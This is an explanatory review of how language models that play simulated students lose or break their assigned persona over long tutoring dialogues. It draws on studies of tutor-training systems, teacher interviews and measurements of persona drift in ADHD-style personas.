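# Hallucination and inconsistent behaviour in language models that play students over long dialogues

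## What are simulated students, and in what sense do they hallucinate?

A simulated student is a computer program that plays a learner in a conversation. It answers a tutor's questions, asks for help and makes mistakes. Most recent simulated students run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructed to reply as a particular learner would. Over a long conversation, the student may contradict something it said ten minutes earlier, or solve a problem that it could not start a moment before. Researchers call some of these failures hallucination, though not quite in the everyday sense of the word.

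Simulated students are older than language models. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) traces them back to the rule-based tutoring systems of the 1980s and 1990s. The builders of those systems wrote out a learner's knowledge by hand and had to anticipate every error. This took a lot of work, but the result was predictable, since a program with a faulty subtraction rule applied that rule every time. A language model needs only a description in ordinary sentences and can talk about almost anything, but it has no such rule to follow. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in such a model ties its replies to an explicit record of what the learner knows. Its mistakes may therefore only look like a student's, without coming from a misconception, a systematic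 wrong idea that produces predictable wrong answers.

### What they are for

Tutors and teachers use simulated students for practice. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trainee teacher who rehearses adapting a lesson for a pupil with attention difficulties before meeting a real class. School placements offer few hours and don't guarantee that a trainee will meet any particular kind of pupil, and a beginner's mistakes there affect real children.

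Developers of AI tutors are the other large group of users. *Who Am I?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes student simulation as a key part of building automated tutors because it helps evaluate and train them. The training often uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out replies and the scores they receive shape its later ones. Doing this at scale with real students is hard, so many developers prompt a second language model to play the student.

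Simulated students also let designers try out lessons, curricula and tests at low risk before a class sees them. In "learning by teaching", a real pupil comes to understand a topic better by explaining it to a simulated novice.

All of these uses assume that the simulated student keeps behaving as its designer described. A tutor who practises on a reluctant pupil learns little about reluctance if it disappears by itself. In a test of an AI tutor, the problem is harder to see, because the tutor may get credit for progress that the simulation made up. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) says that the results of such a test become meaningless if a supposed beginner starts responding like an expert.

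### How a language model plays a student

According to *StudentSim* (2026), the usual way to simulate a student is to write a description of the learner, place it before the conversation, and let the model continue from there. This description, called the persona, sets out the traits, knowledge and behaviour that the model is to play. It usually goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation.

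Personas vary widely in what they specify. The simplest prompt in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model to behave as much like a student as possible and discourages long messages, but does not specify whether the student can already solve the problem. Another version adds five personality traits, each set to low, neutral or high. The personas of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues specify how often a pupil shows particular signs of inattention or restlessness.

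The examples below use an invented persona, Mia, who is eleven and shy. She never replies in more than ten words. She adds fractions by adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. She is working on ½ + ⅓, for which her method gives ⅖. The correct answer is ⅚.

When the tutor writes a first message, the software sends the model the persona, the problem and that message, and the model writes Mia's reply. After the tutor's next message, the software sends the persona, the problem and the whole transcript, which now includes Mia's reply and the new message. All the text the model receives each time is its context. In this basic arrangement, nothing outside the context records what Mia has understood so far, so the model has to infer it again for every reply.

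Scarlatos and colleagues write the task in one line:

$$\hat{s}_i \sim \mathcal{M}_S(s \mid s_{<i},\; t_{\le i},\; q,\; P)$$

The student's utterances are written *s* and the tutor's *t*, numbered in order. The problem is *q*, and the prompt, including any persona, is *P*. The model is 𝓜 with the subscript *S*, and the hat on the first *s* marks an utterance as generated. The model draws the student's next utterance at random, with probabilities that depend on the student's earlier utterances, the tutor's utterances up to and including the latest, the problem, and the prompt.

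Two features of the formula matter for long conversations. First, the wavy sign means "sampled from", so the same persona and transcript can yield different replies. Second, Mia's faulty method enters only through *P*, as one sentence among many, and the model can still add fractions correctly.

The formula also doesn't distinguish testing from use. Scarlatos and colleagues test their simulators on transcripts of real tutoring, where the earlier student utterances came from a child, but in live practice they come from the model itself. An out-of-character reply then becomes part of the evidence for the next reply, so a single mistake can become a lasting trait of the simulated student.

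Studies measure conversation length differently. Scarlatos and colleagues count each message, from either side, as a turn. Leins and colleagues do the same, so their 28-turn conversations contain 14 student replies. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues count a message and its answer as one turn, so nine turns contain nine student replies. Counting student replies gives a fairer comparison.

### Four ways to fall out of character

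**Forgetting earlier turns.** Suppose Mia has told the tutor that she drew two pizzas to help her. Some minutes later, the tutor writes, "Look at your drawing again," and Mia replies, "What drawing? I haven't drawn anything." Her reply contradicts the transcript. "Forgetting" is a loose word for this, because the full earlier message may still be in the model's context.

**Breaking an instruction.** In a second invented exchange, the tutor asks, "Ready to start?" and Mia answers, "Yes, I'm ready, and I have my pencil and my worksheet right here." A child might well say this, and it contradicts nothing said before, but it is thirteen words long and the persona allows at most ten. This kind of failure can happen as early as the first reply.

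Leins and colleagues define **persona drift** as the gradual divergence of a model's behaviour from its assigned role. In an invented example, a tutor asks Mia, a simulated student, "Can you tell me how you did it?" early in the dialogue, and she answers, "Not really." Thirty replies later, she answers the same question with, "Sure! I love explaining this stuff." Each answer in between was slightly bolder than the last, and no single one looked wrong.

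The last invented exchange shows a sudden unsupported shift. Mia has just answered ⅖. The tutor writes only, "Have another look," and Mia replies, "Use sixths. Three plus two is five, so five sixths." Nobody has mentioned sixths, her persona doesn't include the method, and the tutor's remark doesn't hint at it.

Pan, Schmucker and colleagues (2025), who built the tutor-training system *TutorUp*, reported forgetting, broken instructions and sudden shifts together. The categories overlap. For example, Mia's leap to five sixths also breaks the part of her persona that describes how she adds. Separating them is still useful because each requires a different check. An observer can find forgetting by checking replies against the transcript, broken instructions by checking them against the prompt, and sudden shifts by comparing neighbouring replies. Drift may be noticeable only when the observer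 compares the start of a conversation with its end.

A change in behaviour does not by itself show that the simulation has failed, however, because shy children do warm to a patient tutor and pupils are meant to learn. Whether the talkative Mia is a failure depends on whether the tutor did anything that would draw such a child out, and on what changes the designer meant to allow, which many personas leave open. Yuan and colleagues therefore want developers to declare what the learner knows at the start, where its errors come from, and whether and how its knowledge may change. Without such a statement, two observers can read the same transcript and disagree about whether it shows drift or learning.

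### A correct answer can be the hallucination

People ordinarily say a chatbot hallucinates when it confidently states something false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", and cites a chatbot that gave three different titles, all wrong, for one researcher's dissertation.

Specialists also use "hallucination" more broadly. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be checked against them. A faithfulness hallucination is inconsistent with the user's instruction, the text the user supplied, or the model's own output. In one of their examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model responds that the capital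 of France is Paris. The response is true, but it is still a faithfulness hallucination because the user asked for a translation.

Role-play belongs mostly to the second family. *Character-LLM* (2023), a study of models that play historical and fictional figures, uses the term "character hallucination" for knowledge that does not fit a character's identity or era. Its example is a person from ancient Rome who, when asked how to program in Python, starts coding instead of looking confused. *TimeChara* (2024) narrows the problem to a particular moment in a character's life. It would be an error, for example, for Harry Potter to mention his future wife in his fifth year at school. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) splits the task of avoiding such errors into two parts. The model has to recognise that a question lies beyond the character's knowledge, and then hold back a fact that it may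 well have.

These definitions come from work on famous characters and are harder to apply to students. The Roman should not know any Python, but an eleven-year-old who usually adds fractions badly might get one right by luck, or half-remember a method from last year. A simulated student can also get effort, mood and manners wrong, as well as knowledge. The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) has a broader definition that suits students better, covering any behaviour that does not fit the assigned role.

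A simulated student hallucinates when it gives a reply or changes its behaviour in a way that neither its persona nor the dialogue supports. This doesn't depend on whether the reply is true, as four possible answers from Mia show.

| Mia's answer to ½ + ⅓ | What the tutor has just done | Correct? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅖ | Set the problem | No | Yes, her method gives this answer |
| ⅚ | Worked through sixths with her | Yes | Yes, the dialogue explains it |
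| ⅚ | Written "Have another look" | Yes | No |
| ⅙ | Set the problem | No | No, it comes from multiplying |

The problem in the third row is called competence leakage, which means the student shows knowledge or reasoning that it lacks according to its profile. The fourth row is easier to overlook because a wrong answer looks student-like. But ⅙ does not follow from Mia's misconception, and a tutor who tried to diagnose her thinking from it would reach the wrong conclusion. Yuan and colleagues therefore ask that errors follow from the learner's stated gaps and stay the same across equivalent problems, and that the student perform at its normal level outside those gaps.

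The definition should allow for some harmless invention. No persona covers everything, so if the tutor asks Mia about her weekend, the model has to make something up. Her persona may not support a story about her brother's birthday party, but the story does no harm, and a student who refused to invent anything would be a poor practice partner. The invented brother becomes a fault if Mia later turns out to be an only child. Inventions are serious when they affect what the tutor is trying to judge, such as what the student understands or how willing she is to try.

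Hallucination in simulated students also needs a different remedy. A common way to reduce false statements is to give the model better access to facts, but this doesn't help when the model is playing a student who should not know those facts and should show ignorance or decline to answer.

### Steady is not the same as lifelike

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inconsistency in simulated students, either of which can occur without the other. A student can change within a conversation, as when Mia starts shy and ends up chatty. A student can also vary between conversations. If a developer started Mia twenty times from the same persona, she might be steady throughout each conversation, but nearly silent in some and merely quiet in others.

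Whether change within a conversation or variation between conversations matters more depends on the use. A trainee who holds a single practice session will notice change within it but cannot see variation between sessions. For a developer comparing two AI tutors, variation between conversations is at least as serious, since one tutor may have been given an easier version of Mia by chance. Running many conversations with each tutor averages out some of that luck, but not drift that goes the same way every time.

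Both of these are questions of stability, meaning whether the simulated student stays the same. Validity is whether it resembles real students, and neither property guarantees the other. A Mia who answers every question in flawless, courteous prose could be perfectly stable but unlike any real eleven-year-old. A simulation can also give replies that some real child might give but that don't all fit the same child, and a reader who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) makes a related distinction between sounding like a student and behaving like one.

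A simulated student that never varied would not be lifelike either. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that a human characteristic can depend on the situation and need not show in every part of a conversation. A restless pupil might sit still for a story, and a shy one might talk at length about her dog. A simulation that reproduced this variation would lose points on a measure that rewards sameness.

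## What goes wrong when tutors and teachers talk to simulated students?

TutorUp is a training system for volunteers on JANN, a non-profit platform in Mexico that offers children free online mathematics lessons. Most of the volunteers are college students, and they start after a brief interview and three hours of training. Pan and colleagues surveyed 86 of them and found that keeping pupils engaged was the hardest part of the job. From a second survey of 102 tutors, they identified four typical situations: pupils who take no interest, pupils who lack confidence, groups that learn at different speeds, and tired pupils.

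In TutorUp, a tutor picks one of these situations and chats by text with three simulated students aged ten or eleven. The tutor can read each student's age, personality and knowledge of the subject beforehand, but not their initial behaviour, such as an unwillingness to answer. The class works on a simple problem, such as one about a farm with 120 fruit trees and twice as many apple trees as pear trees. The tutor has to get the students involved, and a correct answer doesn't prove that they are, since a bored student can guess or copy a classmate.

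The students run on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Pan and colleagues set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, to 0. At that setting the model nearly always chooses the most probable word, so deliberately random sampling can't explain the failures that followed.

### The student prompt and the pipeline

Each student's prompt has three parts. Under the scenario context, the model must play a disengaged pupil in an online mathematics class, make the tutor's job challenging, and work on the given problem. The student information gives the name, age, characteristics, understanding of the problem and initial behaviour, and includes the instruction that engagement "starts low but may increase if the tutor's strategies are effective". Under the output requirements, replies must be brief, natural and polite, and reflect a disengaged student.

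Pan and colleagues added the sentence about rising engagement to fix an earlier mistake. Their first prompt set a fixed behaviour for the student, and the simulated students stayed disengaged whatever the tutor did. The revised prompt makes that behaviour a starting point and allows the student to become more engaged. However, its output requirements still call for disengaged replies, even after the tutor has engaged the student.

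With three students in the room, the software also has to settle who speaks and when. A single agent, meaning one model with one set of instructions, could have managed both the order of speakers and their words. The designers rejected this because such an agent easily lost context and coherence in longer dialogues. They split the work in what they call the BigPicture-Character pipeline:

1. The tutor writes a message, and the software adds it to a dialogue list that all the agents share.
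2. The BigPicture agent treats the list as an unfinished story and picks the next speaker. Its prompt contains the scenario, the three student profiles and the mathematics problem, but it writes none of the dialogue.
3. If it picks a student, say Lily, the software calls Lily's own agent, which writes her reply.
4. The software adds that reply to the shared list, and the BigPicture agent picks again, perhaps choosing James.
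5. When it picks the tutor, the system stops and waits for the tutor to type.

This gives each agent a narrower job, but every agent still works from the whole growing conversation, so an odd reply from Lily becomes part of the context for James too. Pan and colleagues give no measured comparison of the pipeline with a single agent. Their evidence for splitting the work is what they saw during development.

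### Forgetting and sudden engagement

The BigPicture agent needed extra rules. For example, all the students had to return the tutor's greeting, and only a limited number of student messages could appear in a row before the tutor got a turn. As conversations grew longer, the agents sometimes departed from their instructions. Students "forgot" earlier parts of the conversation and began to answer one at a time unless the tutor addressed them directly. The second fault probably comes from the choice of speaker rather than any student's character, but it still leaves the tutor with little practice in handling a group.

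Pan and colleagues also warn of hallucinated behaviour, such as a disengaged student who suddenly gives detailed answers. To prevent this, they instructed the model to adjust the student's behaviour gradually in response to the tutor.

Nobody measured how often these failures occurred or whether the instruction reduced them, so the claim that the instruction "helps prevent" sudden shifts is the designers' impression. The paper doesn't report how many student replies came before a conversation went wrong, and it doesn't compare transcripts with and without the instruction. The designers call for quantitative measures, and Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues are among those who have since measured drift. Pan and colleagues suggest that later systems might add some form of memory to address the forgetting.

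The instruction is also vague. A student could warm up "gradually" over three replies or over thirty, and the prompt doesn't specify which of the tutor's actions should have an effect. The model has to decide when a student's engagement shifts and by how much.

Suppose a tutor asks a bored simulated student about her favourite game and then rewrites the fruit-tree problem around it. If she stays bored, the tutor can't tell whether the idea was poor, it needed more time, or the model ignored it. Even if she cheers up, the tutor can't be sure the idea helped, since she might have cheered up anyway.

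### The 16-person study

To test whether TutorUp helps tutors, Pan and colleagues compared it with a plainer system. Their 16 participants had less than 30 hours of online teaching experience and no formal tutor training. Four were tutors from JANN and twelve were university students in China and the United States. Everyone trained with both systems, and half started with TutorUp. The plainer system described a scenario in text, prompted the participant to write down some strategies, and returned a standard table of strategies as feedback.

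After each training session, participants had ten minutes to engage a group of simulated students. Two experienced tutors then rated the transcripts on a scale from 1 to 3, without knowing which system the participant had just trained with.

| What the experienced tutors rated | Result |
|---|---|
| Tutor chose appropriate strategies | TutorUp higher, 2.47 against 2.06 (p < 0.05) |
| Tutor used strategies effectively | No significant difference (p = 0.09) |
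| Tutor made strategies accessible to students | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Students became more engaged | No significant difference (p = 0.23) |

The averages favoured TutorUp on all four measures. For student engagement, though, the p-value was 0.23, so a gap at least this large would appear in about 23 of every 100 such studies even if the two kinds of training worked equally well. The study therefore did not support the hypothesis that TutorUp leads to more engaged students. It doesn't rule out an effect either, because the sample was small and each participant practised only one scenario per system.

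Pan and colleagues blame the simulation. Since the model controls when engagement changes, a tutor can choose better strategies and get no better response. During training, some participants applied the strategies TutorUp suggested and noticed that the students seemed no more engaged. The explanation is plausible but untested. It also casts doubt on the test, which used the same kind of simulated student as the training. If those students don't respond reliably to good tutoring, their engagement is a poor measure of how well someone tutors.

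Participants rated the system above the plainer one on everything except ease of use, where the two did not differ significantly. Most found the simulated students quite realistic, but one doubted that ten-year-olds write without grammatical errors, and another found the students too straightforward and logical. A third thought them too slow, because they struggled with problems that should have been easy at their age.

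### What teachers noticed elsewhere

Teachers who used quite different software made similar complaints. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers in the United Kingdom and Canada who had tutored simulated sixth-graders in an average of 35 conversations each. The conversations are part of MathDial, a public collection of 2,861 tutoring dialogues. Its simulated students ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an older model than GPT-4o. The model first wrote an incorrect solution to a word problem and then played a student who believed it.

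Two-thirds of the teachers said that the student sometimes didn't seem to be following the earlier conversation. In the paper's example, a student called Cody states that a week has seven days, but when the teacher asks how many weeks there are in 70 days, he answers ten weeks and seven days. Teachers also found that a student's knowledge sometimes made huge jumps instead of building up step by step. Some students abandoned their solution as soon as the teacher questioned it, while others got stuck. Of 377 written comments teachers had left in MathDial, 51 mentioned repetitive answers.

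The teachers found some of this behaviour realistic. Eight of the 12 said the simulated students lost the thread, and eight said real pupils do too, so at least four made both points. One said of such pupils, "They always contradict themselves, and always say random things." Most of the teachers also recognised the stuck student from their own classrooms, and Martynova and colleagues advise designers to keep that behaviour because tutors need to practise dealing with it.

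The students' attentiveness was less familiar to the teachers. Ten of the 12 found the simulated students rather attentive, whereas their own classes ranged from keen to uninterested. Eight said that some of their real pupils give up or go quiet when they can't solve a problem, which the simulated students never did. One teacher said "There was always a reattempt", and another noticed that they asked no questions to help themselves understand. A simulated student may therefore keep trying politely after it has lost track of the conversation, and a tutor who takes willingness as a sign of following will misjudge it.

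The simulated students also talked too much, producing 68% of the words in their conversations, while students in several collections of real lessons produced between 12% and 34%. The gap is wide, although the comparison is loose because some of the real lessons involved whole classes or language learning.

Teachers marked 21% of the MathDial dialogues as untypical of a sixth-grader, and these averaged 16 turns, against 12 for the rest. They may have been longer because the students stayed confused, rather than because the simulation deteriorated with length. Teachers resolved the student's confusion in only 43% of the untypical dialogues, compared with 83% of the others. The dialogues were also fairly short, since 16 turns contain only 16 student replies even if a turn means a full exchange.

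Models newer than GPT-3.5 make mistakes of the same kind. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 transcripts of teachers talking to simulated pupils. Annotators had already found at least one departure from the pupil's knowledge profile in every transcript, so the study can show what kinds of departure occur but not how common they are. Knowledge or procedures beyond the profile made up 66.9% of the departures in a third-grade subtraction lesson and 55.4% in a fifth-grade science lesson, both using GPT-5.3-chat, and 36.5% in a first-grade addition lesson using the older GPT-4o.

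Xu and colleagues then retested the moments in the two newer lessons when simulated pupils had known too much. Given only the teacher's question, GPT-5.3-chat broke the pupil's profile again in 61.7% of the subtraction cases and 21.6% of the science cases. With the original conversation replayed before the question, the rates rose to 88.3% and 37.3%. Part of this increase may come from the choice of cases, since each had gone wrong in that same conversation. When the model generated the pupil's earlier replies afresh, the rates were 70.0% and 33.3%, still higher than for the question alone. A developer who tests a persona with single questions may therefore miss failures that teachers will meet in conversation.

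Such lapses also matter because trainees have to suspend disbelief, treating the simulated student as real for the length of the exercise. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching via LLM-enhanced simulations*, interviewed 12 trainee teachers after a session with simulated students. The trainees found the session realistic and engaging, and the interviews suggested that it benefited their teaching skills. But suspending disbelief was harder because of slow responses, a weak grasp of complex situations, inconsistencies in how the simulated students thought, and feedback that didn't fit. Trainees can therefore notice flaws and still find the exercise worthwhile, though twelve interviews can't establish how many lapses would change that.

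### An automatic scorer can accept a bad excuse

Teachers catch these problems slowly, one conversation at a time, and developers would like to automate the work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Student Simulation for Metacognitive Cultivation*, tried to do so for simulated students who have difficulty learning and need advice on how to study. They generated profiles at random from personality types and questionnaire answers. One language model questioned each student about contradictions in its profile and also held an open conversation with the student. A language model scorer rated the results out of ten, and human experts checked a sample of its ratings.

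In one case, the profile described a student with low conscientiousness but a personality type that suggested an organised, detail-oriented person. When asked about this, the student said that planners and a routine helped with staying focused. The scorer found the explanation coherent and gave 7 out of 10, while the human experts gave 4. The experts pointed out a contradiction the scorer had missed: the student reported no distraction in class, although the profile described someone easily distracted from learning tasks. They also noted that the student came across as active in solving problems, contrary to the profile.

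The scorer also made the opposite mistake, giving 4 out of 10 to an anxious student who reported no trouble with tests because it treated the combination as a contradiction. The experts gave an average of 7.3, as they saw nothing odd in a student who worries and still does well. Both gave low scores to an obvious role reversal, in which a student who was supposed to seek advice began giving it (2 from the scorer and 3.3 from the experts). Li and colleagues conclude that the scorer is good at finding explicit conflicts but sometimes fails to account for how complicated real students are.

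At first, none of the five students it rated highest were among those the experts preferred. Li and colleagues then adjusted each student's score towards the scores of students with similar profiles, which raised the precision of the top five from zero to 0.4.

Keeping only the high-scoring students also raised the share who had strong self-regulation and strong belief in their own ability to learn. The models tended to sound confident and well organised whatever the profile, so profiles that matched this manner scored well on consistency. A developer who filters this way may end up with fewer of the struggling learners that the exercise requires.

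### Can flawed practice still be useful?

Pan and colleagues argue that even if simulated students aren't accurate, they can familiarise tutors with teaching strategies and typical patterns of disengagement, and so help them respond better in real lessons. Their study gives this some support, because participants chose more appropriate strategies after using TutorUp.

Dickey, Saravanan and colleagues add supporting evidence from GLOW, a simulation they used to prepare 266 graduate teaching assistants in a computer science department. The assistants improved over repeated attempts, and reported more confidence about difficult cases than others who had spent comparable effort on discussion and a quiz. But the assistants may have got better at the simulation without getting better at teaching, and their greater confidence doesn't show that they were more skilled.

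Tufino (2026), in *A multi-agent AI classroom based on dual-process reasoning hazards*, examined both how trainees taught simulated students and how they diagnosed student errors in writing afterwards. Fifteen graduate students on a physics education course learned to recognise several ways in which reasoning goes wrong, and to match each with a different kind of question. Then, mostly in pairs, they taught five simulated students, each designed to reason in its own way about a friction problem. For the 11 participants with complete results, written diagnoses of student errors improved significantly (p = 0.014). However, the study had no control group, and the class discussed the session before the second test, so the simulation may not account for all of the improvement. During the session, the participants asked mostly the same kind of guiding question whichever student they were addressing.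 Tufino interprets this gap between their written diagnoses and their teaching as a normal stage in learning to teach. On that reading, even a session that trainees don't teach well has some value, because the transcripts show an instructor what they still need to learn.

The strength of the designers' defence depends on what a tutor is supposed to learn. To practise asking an open question instead of giving away the answer, a tutor needs only a partner who gives them the chance. Learning which questions work also requires the partner's reactions to depend on the question. Pan and colleagues claim this benefit too, describing the simulated students' reactions as feedback that teachers can use to judge a strategy. This claim is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the engagement result, which is that the reactions may not follow from good tutoring at all.

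Trainees readily learn from reactions that mean nothing, as an older system shows. In *GPTeach*, Markel, Opferman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 play two students who come to a teaching assistant for help with programming. The prompt contained the setting, the two personas, a short recap of their main traits and the conversation so far. The researchers counted 100 failures among 1,082 student engagements. In about 95 of the failures, the system produced no reply.

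In roughly three-quarters of the silences, it was unclear whether the participant had recognised the silence as a fault. One participant thought "maybe I was too intimidating" and decided to be more reassuring. Another concluded that the question had been too hard. Participants rephrased or asked something else 68% of the time. In 24% of cases, they assumed the students had what they needed and moved on to the next session. Rephrasing is a sensible response to a silent pupil, so some of this practice may have been useful. But the silences were not evidence of how well anyone taught, so a participant who came away believing that their manner frightens students had drawn a false conclusion.

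Only about five of the 100 failures in GPTeach were unrealistic replies, but Markel and colleagues also report that the personas were difficult to maintain and that the two students sometimes sounded alike. The students generally accepted whatever instruction they received, good or bad. A count of strange replies misses this fault because each polite "thank you" looks normal. Accepting bad instruction is arguably worse for training than the silences were, since a tutor who explains things badly gets no sign of it.

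Unrealistic students can also change how people teach. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (Cao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 15 pre-service teachers each held five conversations with Josh, a simulated fifth-grader looking for a fraction between ⅔ and ⅞. They complained that he was sometimes "talking too much" or "being too smart", and said this affected their attempts to draw out his thinking, the skill they had come to practise.

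Cao and colleagues later asked five pre-service teachers and three researchers to try revised versions of Josh. Three of the eight said they moved towards direct instruction when he expressed strong uncertainty. Three also found his uncertainty inconsistent, particularly when he already knew the answer. If a simulated student claims not to know something he has just shown he knows, the tutor may practise explaining when another question would have been better.

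*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) raises the same concern about simulated witnesses used to train lawyers. It warns that practice with an agent who is unrealistically compliant, rigid or unchanging "may teach the wrong lessons". This is an argument, not a result, and the paper calls for controlled trials to find out whether more realistic simulations produce better-trained people.

Student simulations need such trials too. Pan and colleagues tested their tutors on more simulated students, and Tufino tested written diagnosis. More than 800 novice teachers on an online programming course later used GPTeach, but there was no control group because the course staff wanted everyone to have access. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues consider simulated students good enough for early trials of an idea and for low-stakes work, but not a replacement for observing real students when the stakes are high.

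In the meantime, instructors can limit the damage by discussing the transcripts with trainees. In Tufino's course, the class went through excerpts in the next lesson. A discussion like that can show trainees that a simulated student was unresponsive or oddly knowledgeable because of a fault in the software, before they draw conclusions about their own teaching.

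## How much of the assigned character is lost as a conversation goes on?

Tutors and teachers have noticed simulated students changing character during a conversation, but their reports don't say how fast this happens. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured the change in simulated students whose personas describe signs of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Over nine replies, the students' descriptions of themselves barely changed, but judges who read only the conversation found that about a quarter of the character was lost.

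### Scoring the same student twice

The Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, a psychological questionnaire, has matching forms for the person being assessed and for an observer. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues took twelve items from each form. Each item scores from 0 to 3, so the total for each form runs from 0 to 36, and a higher total means more signs of ADHD. The questionnaire is meant for adults, so a score doesn't show that a simulated pupil resembles a real child with ADHD, but scores from the start and end of a conversation can still be compared.

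For the self-report, the model playing the student fills in the questionnaire in character. The observer rating is the average of scores from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each read what the student said without seeing the persona.

The personas draw on the World Health Organization's description of ADHD and come in high, moderate and low intensity. These labels reflect how often symptoms occur according to the prompt, and are not diagnoses. A fourth, default persona says only "You are a student." The researchers wrote each intensity in three formats, which they intended as equivalents:

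- The text format uses adverbs. A high-intensity student "frequently" struggles to pay attention, and a moderate one "sometimes" does.
- The scale format sets inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity at 6, 3 or 1 out of 7 and briefly explains each number.
- The paraphrased format rewords the text version and changes the order of its points.

Five models played the students: the three that also served as judges, plus DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

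### The same persona from a fresh start

The first experiment measured variation between conversations. A model received a persona, wrote a first-person account of a school day or workday, and then filled in the questionnaire. Each of the 4,962 accounts started from an empty context.

In the school version, high-intensity students gave themselves 30.2 points on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.8. Moderate students averaged 18.0, with a standard deviation of 5.0. The observers' scores also varied more for moderate students, with a standard deviation of 4.8 against 2.6. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that models were trained on plenty of text about clear cases of ADHD and about typical children, but little about people in between. They add that mild ADHD varies in real people too.

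Part of the scatter comes from pooling five models and three formats, which produced different levels of "moderate". Gemini's moderate students gave themselves 12.1 points on average and DeepSeek's 21.6. The scale format ("3 out of 7") produced an average of 14.2 and the text format ("sometimes") 20.4. Claude's moderate students had a standard deviation of only 1.0 in their self-reports, less than its high-intensity students had, although the observers' ratings of them varied more (3.2). A developer who uses one model and one wording may therefore get a more consistent moderate student than the pooled figure suggests.

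The oddest result came from the default students, who averaged 18.2 on the questionnaire, about the same as the moderate personas, although their persona didn't mention ADHD. Observers gave their accounts of a school day only 4.4 points. The comparison isn't quite even, because the other students were told to show how ADHD affects their day and the default students weren't. Still, the default students came across as fairly ordinary, when a developer who relied on the questionnaire would have expected them to be restless and distractible.

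### Free conversation and fixed questions

In the second experiment, the student talked to a friend about the school day. In a parallel version, the model played a working adult talking to a friend about the workday. Each of the 3,952 conversations was meant to run for nine student replies. In the free condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the friend, an attentive listener who asked short, open questions. In the scripted condition, the software sent nine fixed messages, made up of three questions with two follow-ups each. For one question, the student had to imagine a teacher explaining something for 20 to 30 minutes and describe their inner experience and behaviour. The other two were about group work and homework. The follow-ups were the same each time, whatever the student had answered: "Can you help me understand that better?" and "What do you mean by that?"

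After the third, sixth and ninth replies, the researchers copied the conversation and put the questionnaire to the copy, so that it never became part of the dialogue itself. The observers rated only the three latest exchanges. These are the averages for the school version:

| Persona | Conversation | Self-report after replies 3, 6 and 9 | Observer rating of replies 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
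| High | Free | 27.9, 27.9, 28.0 | 16.0, 13.4, 12.0 |
| High | Scripted | 29.7, 29.6, 29.7 | 18.2, 18.2, 18.1 |
| Moderate | Free | 16.2, 15.9, 15.9 | 12.3, 10.4, 9.4 |
| Moderate | Scripted | 17.1, 18.3, 18.3 | 12.8, 12.8, 12.7 |
| Default | Free | 18.0, 17.1, 17.4 | 2.9, 2.6, 2.8 |
| Default | Scripted | 20.8, 21.4, 21.9 | 6.0, 8.2, 8.5 |

In free conversation, the observers' scores for high-intensity students fell by 4.0 points, which is a quarter of their starting score and 11% of the full scale. By the last three replies, these students seemed about as inattentive and restless as the moderate students had in their first three. The moderate students' scores fell by 2.8 points. Low-intensity students scored close to zero throughout, so their scores had little room to fall.

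Among high-intensity students, the standard deviation of the observers' scores grew from 2.7 to 4.1, so by the end some conversations had lost much more of the character than others. Scores fell less in the workplace version, by 3.0 and 2.0 points. Leins and colleagues found a steeper decline in their own conversations without reminders.

With the fixed questions, the observers' scores fell by only 0.1 for both high and moderate students. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues describe the change from 4.0 to 0.1 as a 97% reduction in drift.

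### Does the character fade, or does it have fewer chances to show?

One reading of the free conversations is that the model gradually stops writing as a distractible student and writes more as it would without a persona.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also raise the possibility that the conversation moves on to subjects where ADHD doesn't come up. For example, a student might begin by describing a history lesson she couldn't follow. Her friend then asks about lunch and the weekend, and by the eighth reply she is talking about a film. The observers are instructed to rate only what they can see in the conversation, so her score drops even if the model would still play her as distractible in the next history lesson.

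The steady self-reports don't establish that the model stays in character during the conversation. The persona is still in the context when the model fills in the questionnaire, so the model can work out the answers from it. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that this takes more than copying, because many items don't resemble anything in the persona, such as one about avoiding new challenges through lack of faith in one's abilities. The self-reports therefore show that the model can still apply the persona when a question calls for it, but not whether it does so unprompted, which is what a tutor needs to know.

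Students who answered fixed questions showed as much of the assigned character at the end as at the beginning, so nine replies alone are not enough to make it fade. But those students had not had a free conversation. A more direct test would let a student chat freely for nine replies and then ask about the long explanation in class. If the observers' score returned to about 18, that would suggest the earlier decline came from a lack of occasions to show the character, whereas a score still near 12 would suggest the character had faded.

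The script was also likely to produce a flat line. Observers rated replies in blocks of three, and each block began with a new situation. The order of the situations was random, so every block offered about the same chance to mention symptoms. Some questions, such as one about following a long lesson, may also have worked much like reminders of the persona. Both readings therefore fit the scripted result.

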